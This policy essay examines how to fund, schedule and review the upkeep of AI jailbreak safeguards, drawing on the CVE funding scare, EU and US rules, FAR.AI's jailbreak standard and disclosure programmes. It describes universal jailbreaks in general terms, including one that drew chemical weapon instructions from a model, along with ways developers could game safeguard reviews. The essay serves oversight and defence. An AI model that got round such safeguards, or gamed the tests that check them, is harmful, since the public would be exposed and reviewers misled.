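The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, so that security tools and repair teams everywhere can refer to it in the same way. The US non-profit MITRE manages the programme, which began in 1999 and has relied on federal money for decades, according to CPO Magazine's *CVE Program Gets Stay of Execution With Last-Minute Contract Extension for MITRE*.

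On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that this funding would lapse the next day. After an industry outcry, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months, to 16 March 2026. The $57.8 million also covered databases other than the catalogue.

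The service didn't stop, but the scare led people to plan for a future without CISA. Members of the CVE programme's board launched the CVE Foundation to make the programme more stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that rival organisations were forming to replace the system.

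Involving more organisations makes the service less dependent on one agency, but the same flaw could end up with different names in rival catalogues. The same trade-off would apply to a shared list of AI bypasses. Having several organisations fund a single list would be safer than having each fund its own.

In January 2026, CVE's board heard that the programme's funding would not run out in March. ThreatBeat's *CVE program funding secured easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), citing unnamed sources, says the programme appears to have moved from a discretionary item to a protected line in CISA's budget. That should make another sudden lapse less likely, though CVE would still depend on one agency.

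### Making recurring money secure

One-off grants suit work that stays useful once it is finished, such as research on a cheaper kind of classifier, but they suit upkeep badly. If a grant paid only to build a shared classifier, the classifier would start to weaken once retraining stopped, as the one in the ten-month study of jailbreaks did.

A single grant could pay for upkeep indefinitely only if the returns from investing it covered the yearly cost. Suppose a shared classifier costs $5 million to build and $1 million a year to maintain. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, maintaining it would take an endowment of $25 million, five times the cost of building it. Few funders would give that much for one tool, so a yearly contribution is more realistic.

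But CVE had received recurring funding for decades and still came within hours of losing it. A funder can reduce this risk with a rolling commitment, confirming each year's money three years ahead. If the funder later decides to stop, the staff have time to find another funder or hand over the work.

Several funders are safer than one, provided that they don't all leave together. If five funders each pay a fifth and each independently has a 5% chance of leaving in a given year, there is about a 23% chance of losing at least one but almost no chance of losing all five. Five AI companies may not be independent, because a fall in investment could hit them all at once. A pool that includes governments or philanthropists would be less exposed to such a fall.

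Another danger is that companies under review may influence what the groups they fund publish. The Frontier Model Forum's members pay for it and sit on its board, so it would be awkward for the Forum to strongly criticise one of them. ROOST has promoted a model from OpenAI, one of its funders, though in May 2026 it also added a model from another company, Zentropi, to its community.

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The lab will detect biological threats rather than judge those companies' safeguards, which limits the conflict of interest. If the AI Security Institute relied on the same companies to that extent, they could threaten its work by withdrawing the credits.

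A fund can take companies' money without letting them choose what it supports. The UK institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, pools money from governments and companies. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million and that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also provided support. A levy would also prevent a company from withdrawing its money after a bad test result.

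Public money may also replace money a company would have spent anyway. In the earlier series of $10 million improvements, the developer bought the first without help, so a grant for it would change only who paid. It declined the second, but would have built it with a grant of just over $4 million. Unlike the developer, the government doesn't know how much the developer benefits from each improvement, so the developer could claim to need help with both.

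Free public testing has the same weakness. If a government team does 5,000 hours of testing that a developer would have bought at $200 an hour, the developer saves $1 million and nobody is safer. The trade body techUK had asked for more money for the UK institute (techUK, *Budget Bytes*, 2026). Companies also benefit from an expert and independent tester, so the request doesn't prove that they want to pass on their costs. Governments could spend public hours on work that companies can't do themselves, such as tests based on secret intelligence, and still require developers to maintain their own testing.

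### An illustrative split

The hypothetical developer spends about $30 million a year on its own safeguards. Suppose its share of common work costs another $2 million, and public testing of its models costs $3 million. At $200 an hour, the $3 million would buy 15,000 hours of testing, or 5,000 in each of three domains.

| Part of the bill | Yearly cost | Who pays | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation and wrongful refusals | $5.25 million | Developer | The cost grows with the traffic it earns money from |
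| 40 staff | $20 million | Developer | They work on its own models and users |
| 12 repairs | $4.8 million | Developer | It saves money if it prevents bypasses |
| Shared bypass reports, tools and help for weak developers | $2 million | Industry pool | Other developers benefit too |
| Independent testing | $3 million | Government | The public benefits, and the developer shouldn't choose its own examiner |

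The developer pays about 86% of the total, the pool just under 6% and the government just under 9%. The large private share is fair because the developer profits from the model and controls most of the costs. But the arrangement also needs a legal duty that stops the developer from cutting the staff or leaving bypasses open.

If the developer passed its whole $30 million on to customers, it would have to charge about 0.3 cents more for each of its 10 billion yearly requests, or 6% of the 5 cents each request costs to answer. A 1% levy on its inference spending would raise $5 million, enough to cover the pool and the public testing without taxpayer money. Governments might still pay for some testing because their citizens benefit and because they may want results before a levy becomes law.

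Small developers need a different split. Suppose ten of them would each employ ten people on safeguards, at a total cost of $50 million. If a shared team of ten could do half of each company's safeguard work, such as retraining a common classifier and checking bypass reports, the total would fall to $30 million. Each company would pay $2.5 million for its own five staff and $500,000 for the shared team. If a company still couldn't afford both, the pool could pay its $500,000 for the first two years, provided the company kept its own five staff.

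## Choosing who reviews upkeep, and when

A government that funds upkeep or requires it by law, or an industry pool that funds it, needs to know whether developers are doing the work. Approval at launch can't show this, because a launch test measures only how well a safeguard resists the attacks that testers know about on that date. In the ten-month study of jailbreaks, a certificate issued for the unchanged classifier in the first month would have been badly out of date by the last.

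METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, wrote a template called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Under the template, before releasing a model that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, the developer verifies that thousands of hours of red-teaming can't find a universal jailbreak. Someone then has to decide when to repeat the test.

### Fixed dates and events

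A developer can plan for a review on a fixed date and can't easily avoid it. But if a safeguard weakens the day after a yearly review, it may go unchecked for a year. A review triggered by an event can start much sooner, but only if somebody notices the event and admits that it matters. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing again when a model surpasses the previous best, when a developer adds major features, and when outsiders find new ways around safeguards.

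| Event | What to test again | Who will probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| New model or major feature | Every layer, using the archive of old bypasses | The developer |
| Serious bypass | The repair, related methods and other domains | The developer or whoever reports it |
| Change in traffic | Wrongful refusals and missed attacks among the growing group of users | The developer |
| New attack tool | All safeguards, even if the model hasn't changed | Outside researchers or government testers |

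Suppose a safeguard weakens seriously once a year, at a random time. A yearly review finds the problem after six months on average, and a quarterly review after about 46 days. Suppose instead that events alert the reviewer to 60% of such problems within 14 days, and a half-yearly review finds the rest after an average of 91 days. The overall average is then 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 91, or about 45 days, so two fixed reviews plus event alerts do about as well as four fixed reviews. If the developer underreports events, so that they reveal only 20% of the problems, the average rises to about 76 days.

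A yearly review alone suits cyber safeguards especially poorly, because they may do most of their good in the first six months after launch. For a leading model, a review every six months, plus extra reviews when specific triggers occur, seems a reasonable minimum.

Not every event needs a full investigation. UK AISI describes three levels of testing, where worrying results at one level lead to the next. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work take another week or two, and full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. UK AISI considers it an open question how often the quick tests miss problems that the slower ones would find, so a reviewer should also schedule some expert red-teaming whatever the quick tests show.

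### The reviewer's checklist

A review should cover six things, and a developer that wants to look good can distort its figures on all of them.

| What to check | Bad reading | How a developer could game it | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair time | Serious bypasses stay open longer than last year, or nobody recorded the dates | Start the clock when staff confirm the bypass | Get the date of the report from the person who sent it |
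| Old bypasses retested | A repaired bypass works again, or nobody has retested on the current model | Block and retest only the exact wording in the report | Draw a random sample from the archive and test variations |
| Miss rate on new attacks | The rate rises between reviews | Test with weak attacks or ones used in training | Use outside testers and attacks newer than the last retraining |
| Wrongful refusals | The rate rises for a group such as security professionals | Report one average for all traffic | Ask for rates by group, at the setting that produced the miss rate |
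| Coverage by domain | A high-risk domain has no recent test | Report the best domain or an overall average | Require a result and a test date for each domain |
| Staff and budget | The team shrinks while its work grows | Count people borrowed for a launch | Ask for monthly headcount by task |

Averages can hide the repairs that matter most. If nine repairs take two days each and a tenth takes 200, the median is two days and the mean is about 22. The reviewer should see the longest repair times as well as the averages, with a severity rating for each bypass. The developer could lower some ratings to improve its record, so the reviewer should re-rate a few of the bypasses.

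Retesting doesn't have to cover every repaired bypass. Suppose a developer has repaired 400 bypasses and 20 of them work again on its newest model. A random sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 20. The 96% figure doesn't apply if the developer chooses which 60 to retest.

The figures for missed attacks and wrongful refusals should be read together because a developer can improve either by making the other worse. A sudden fall in wrongful refusals could mean that the classifier has improved, or that someone has made it less sensitive to please customers. Changes in spending also need explaining. In the illustrative budget, more efficient classifiers cut most of the yearly bill without removing anyone from the safeguards team. A fall in spending would be much more worrying if it came from losing half the team.

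Reviewers have no agreed pass mark for these figures. The GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. For now, reviewers can learn more about upkeep by tracking one developer's figures, measured the same way each time, than by comparing two developers that measure differently.

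### What the European code requires

The most detailed rules on upkeep are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. They may meet those duties by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

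Companies that sign this chapter agree to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaking and to have two documents reviewed. One is the company's safety framework, which describes how it manages serious risks. The company must assess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think its approach is no longer adequate. One example in the code is that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective". The company must also assess whether it has followed the framework.

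The other document is a report on each model, in which the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what could make that explanation fail. The company must update the report if the explanation no longer holds, for example after a serious incident or near miss involving its model or a similar one. If a planned change to the model requires updating the report, the company must do so before releasing the change. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time" to update the report.

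For its most capable models, the company must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed. That exception makes sense for risks that come from the model itself, but it works badly for safeguards because attackers can find new methods while the model stays the same. The company can then skip the update just when the safeguards most need checking. It must still assess its framework every year and make an update after a problem, but it can only do the latter if it notices that something is wrong.

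When a company tests its safeguards under the code, it must consider whether anyone has circumvented them and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Its management must oversee the allocation of suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum for these resources and no deadline for fixing a bypass, so a company could follow the code closely and still fix bypasses slowly.

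### What American rules require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have revenues above $500 million to write, publish and comply with a safety framework (California Legislature analysis, 2025). They must also update the framework every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025).

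The duty to comply turns a company's published promises into legal obligations, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little. The state can enforce a commitment to repair serious bypasses within ten days much more easily than a commitment to make "appropriate" repairs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers both SB 53 and the EU's rules, notes that the company's internal practices sometimes go beyond the law. A reviewer should therefore check whether a promise about upkeep appears in the legal framework or only in another company policy, where it may be harder to enforce.

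Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Our invented developer would save $5 million a year by cutting ten of its 40 safeguards staff, so a single maximum penalty wouldn't deter it, though penalties for several violations, or the bad publicity, might.

SB 53 doesn't require independent audits. An earlier version would have required them from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which leaves out smaller developers whose safeguards may be the weakest.

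Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315 includes yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. These audits are useful for upkeep only if they cover results as well as paperwork, because a company can follow its framework and still have classifiers that no longer work.

New York's RAISE Act also covers large developers' safety plans and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

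Two California bills from 2025 concern the reviewers. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI models, which would give developers a defence against some lawsuits. This defence would at first reward developers for good safeguards, but if it outlasted those safeguards, developers would have less reason to pay for upkeep. Any such certificate should lapse unless the developer passes regular retests.

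The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories include Google and xAI, whose models did worst in FAR.AI's tests, so the accord could bring auditors to the companies that most need them. How much it helps upkeep will depend on what the auditors examine and whether anyone else sees their findings.

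| Rule | Status | What it adds on upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | Yearly assessment of the framework, and earlier if safeguards weaken |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yearly update, and a duty to follow the published framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits start in 2028 | Yearly independent audits |
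| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills; no duties unless enacted | Certification of models; a register of auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary | External auditor and board committee |

### A common floor for safeguards

A regulator that wants to test the results of upkeep could use the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published alongside its leaderboard in July 2026. Under it, a model should resist a set of common jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination, in each of the leaderboard's five domains.

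Timm and colleagues base their standard on defences that several leading developers already run and have described publicly, which avoids the question of how much safety is enough. A developer that fails to meet the standard can't claim that the task is impossible, because its competitors have managed it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more thoroughly.

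A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. The first version leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but one got the same model to help with cyberattacks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he has no obvious reason to play down its results.

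The main objection to a published, fixed test is that developers may defend against that test and little else. This risk seems real because companies tend to patch the exact wording of widely shared attacks. That is partly why the researchers adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them.

But the standard is harder to memorise than a list of prompts. Its techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, and each test uses only a sample, so a developer that blocked last year's sample word for word would gain little against a new one. To do well, it would have to block the techniques themselves, which would also protect it from real attackers who use them. FAR.AI also holds some attacks back and plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

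The objection is stronger for techniques outside the set, because a company could train heavily against the published techniques and remain vulnerable to others. A reviewer can check for this by comparing results on published and unpublished attacks of similar difficulty. If 1% of the published attacks succeed and 15% of the unpublished ones do, the company has probably fitted its defences to the test. When FAR.AI revises the standard, it should also run the old version once more on each model. Otherwise a fall in a model's score could mean either weaker safeguards or a harder test.

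The Minimal Standard is a sensible condition for selling a leading model, and it would bring the most improvement at developers with the weakest safeguards. It measures only resistance to attack, so a reviewer would still need the developer's records to check repair times, wrongful refusals and staffing.

### Comparing reviewers

No reviewer combines full access with full independence at a low cost.

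| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Low | Full | Easy to keep | Part of the existing staff bill |
| Paid auditors | Moderate, if someone else chooses them | Set by contract or law | Contracts may hide bad results | Paid per review |
| Embedded evaluators | Moderate; may weaken with time | Close to full, if the company allows it | Need clear rights to report outside | Full-time salaries |
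| Government institutes | High from companies, lower from politics | Often depends on the company's consent | Can handle classified information | Public money |
| Outside researchers | High | Usually an ordinary account | May publish before a repair | Low, apart from rewards |

The developer's staff can check every day and know where the weak points are, but they answer to managers who may want to launch on time. The code's model for large companies gives the job of supporting and monitoring risk management to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. That reduces the conflict of interest, though the company still employs everyone involved.

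Paid auditors are well suited to checking records, such as comparing repair dates with the original reports or headcount with payroll. Testing a classifier takes different skills, so an audit firm may need to hire red-teamers. The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A firm that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet that definition. A regulator or an industry pool could choose the auditor and charge the developer.

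Embedded evaluators work inside the company but for an outside organisation. Amodei called for them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. Anthropic committed to the idea on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who sees the repair queue every week can notice a delay long before the next half-yearly review. But embedded evaluators may grow close to the people they review, and the company could restrict what they see. They should rotate every year or two, and their contracts should let them report a serious problem to a regulator without the company's permission.

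Government institutes can use secret intelligence in their tests, and they have no product to sell. But UK AISI considers the science too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. Institutes also need enough skilled people. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and urged the Commission to copy UK AISI's higher pay and faster hiring.

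Outside review often combines different types of assessment. OpenAI describes three: independent testing, reviews of the company's own methods, and experts trying the model on tasks from their field. Reviewing methods takes less work than running a new test, but the reviewer has to trust that the company reported its data honestly.

The code gives outside evaluators fairly strong rights. Companies must have outsiders test a model before release and give an adequate number of evaluators free access to it afterwards. That access includes the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. But if a company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator for the launch test, it may go ahead without one, as long as it accounts for the extra uncertainty.

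A large developer can afford testing on that scale. Four testers working for 20 eight-hour days at $200 an hour cost $128,000. Covering three domains twice a year would cost $768,000, less than 3% of our developer's $30 million bill. Two full-time embedded evaluators would add $1 million, at the $500,000 a year each assumed for the developer's own staff.

Auditors and embedded evaluators could check the records, and government institutes and outside researchers could test the safeguards. The full findings should go to a regulator. A public summary could give repair times, test dates and results by domain without describing any bypass that still works.

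### Protecting people who report bypasses

Outside researchers can keep testing between formal reviews, but many have no safe way to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that looking for harmful answers breaks developers' usage rules. Some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who report ordinary security flaws. But they often exclude jailbreaks from their reporting schemes, so it's unclear whether the promise covers people who report them.

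OpenAI and Anthropic admit only selected researchers to their bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A researcher whose method also works on a competitor's model might not be free to warn that competitor. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

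Secrecy is useful here because a published jailbreak helps attackers until the developer repairs it. But a confidentiality agreement that never expires also hides slow repairs from reviewers. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar programmes for other domains, and agreements that let researchers inform governments and describe their work in general terms after a repair.

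The EU code already contains part of a safe harbour. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who test responsibly, and not to delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. But someone who finds a bypass using an ordinary account may not count as an evaluator. A law could extend the protection to anyone who reports promptly, obtains no more harmful material than needed to prove the problem, and keeps the method private for a set period.

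That period may need to be longer for AI than for ordinary software. A software update often removes a flaw completely, while a repaired classifier may still miss close variants of the original jailbreak. Google argues that these problems need long-term work from several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some repairs can block a whole family of jailbreaks after a few examples. A fair compromise would be to publish a bypass's existence, severity and repair time on schedule, but withhold the method while it still works.

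Employees need protection too, because they may be the first to know that a repair is late or that a manager has cut the testing budget. SB 53 extends whistleblower protections, and companies agree under the EU code not to retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports, rate them by a common standard, warn every affected company and the relevant governments, and publish how long each model's developer takes to make repairs. Reviewers could then check a company's repair times against the clearinghouse's records. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's existing process.

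FLARE-AI is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. Some may prefer not to, because a written record of a known bypass could help someone sue them later. If the law required developers to acknowledge each report within a few days and keep a dated record of their response, it would be harder for them to ignore reports, and the reviewer would have a reliable starting date for measuring repair time.
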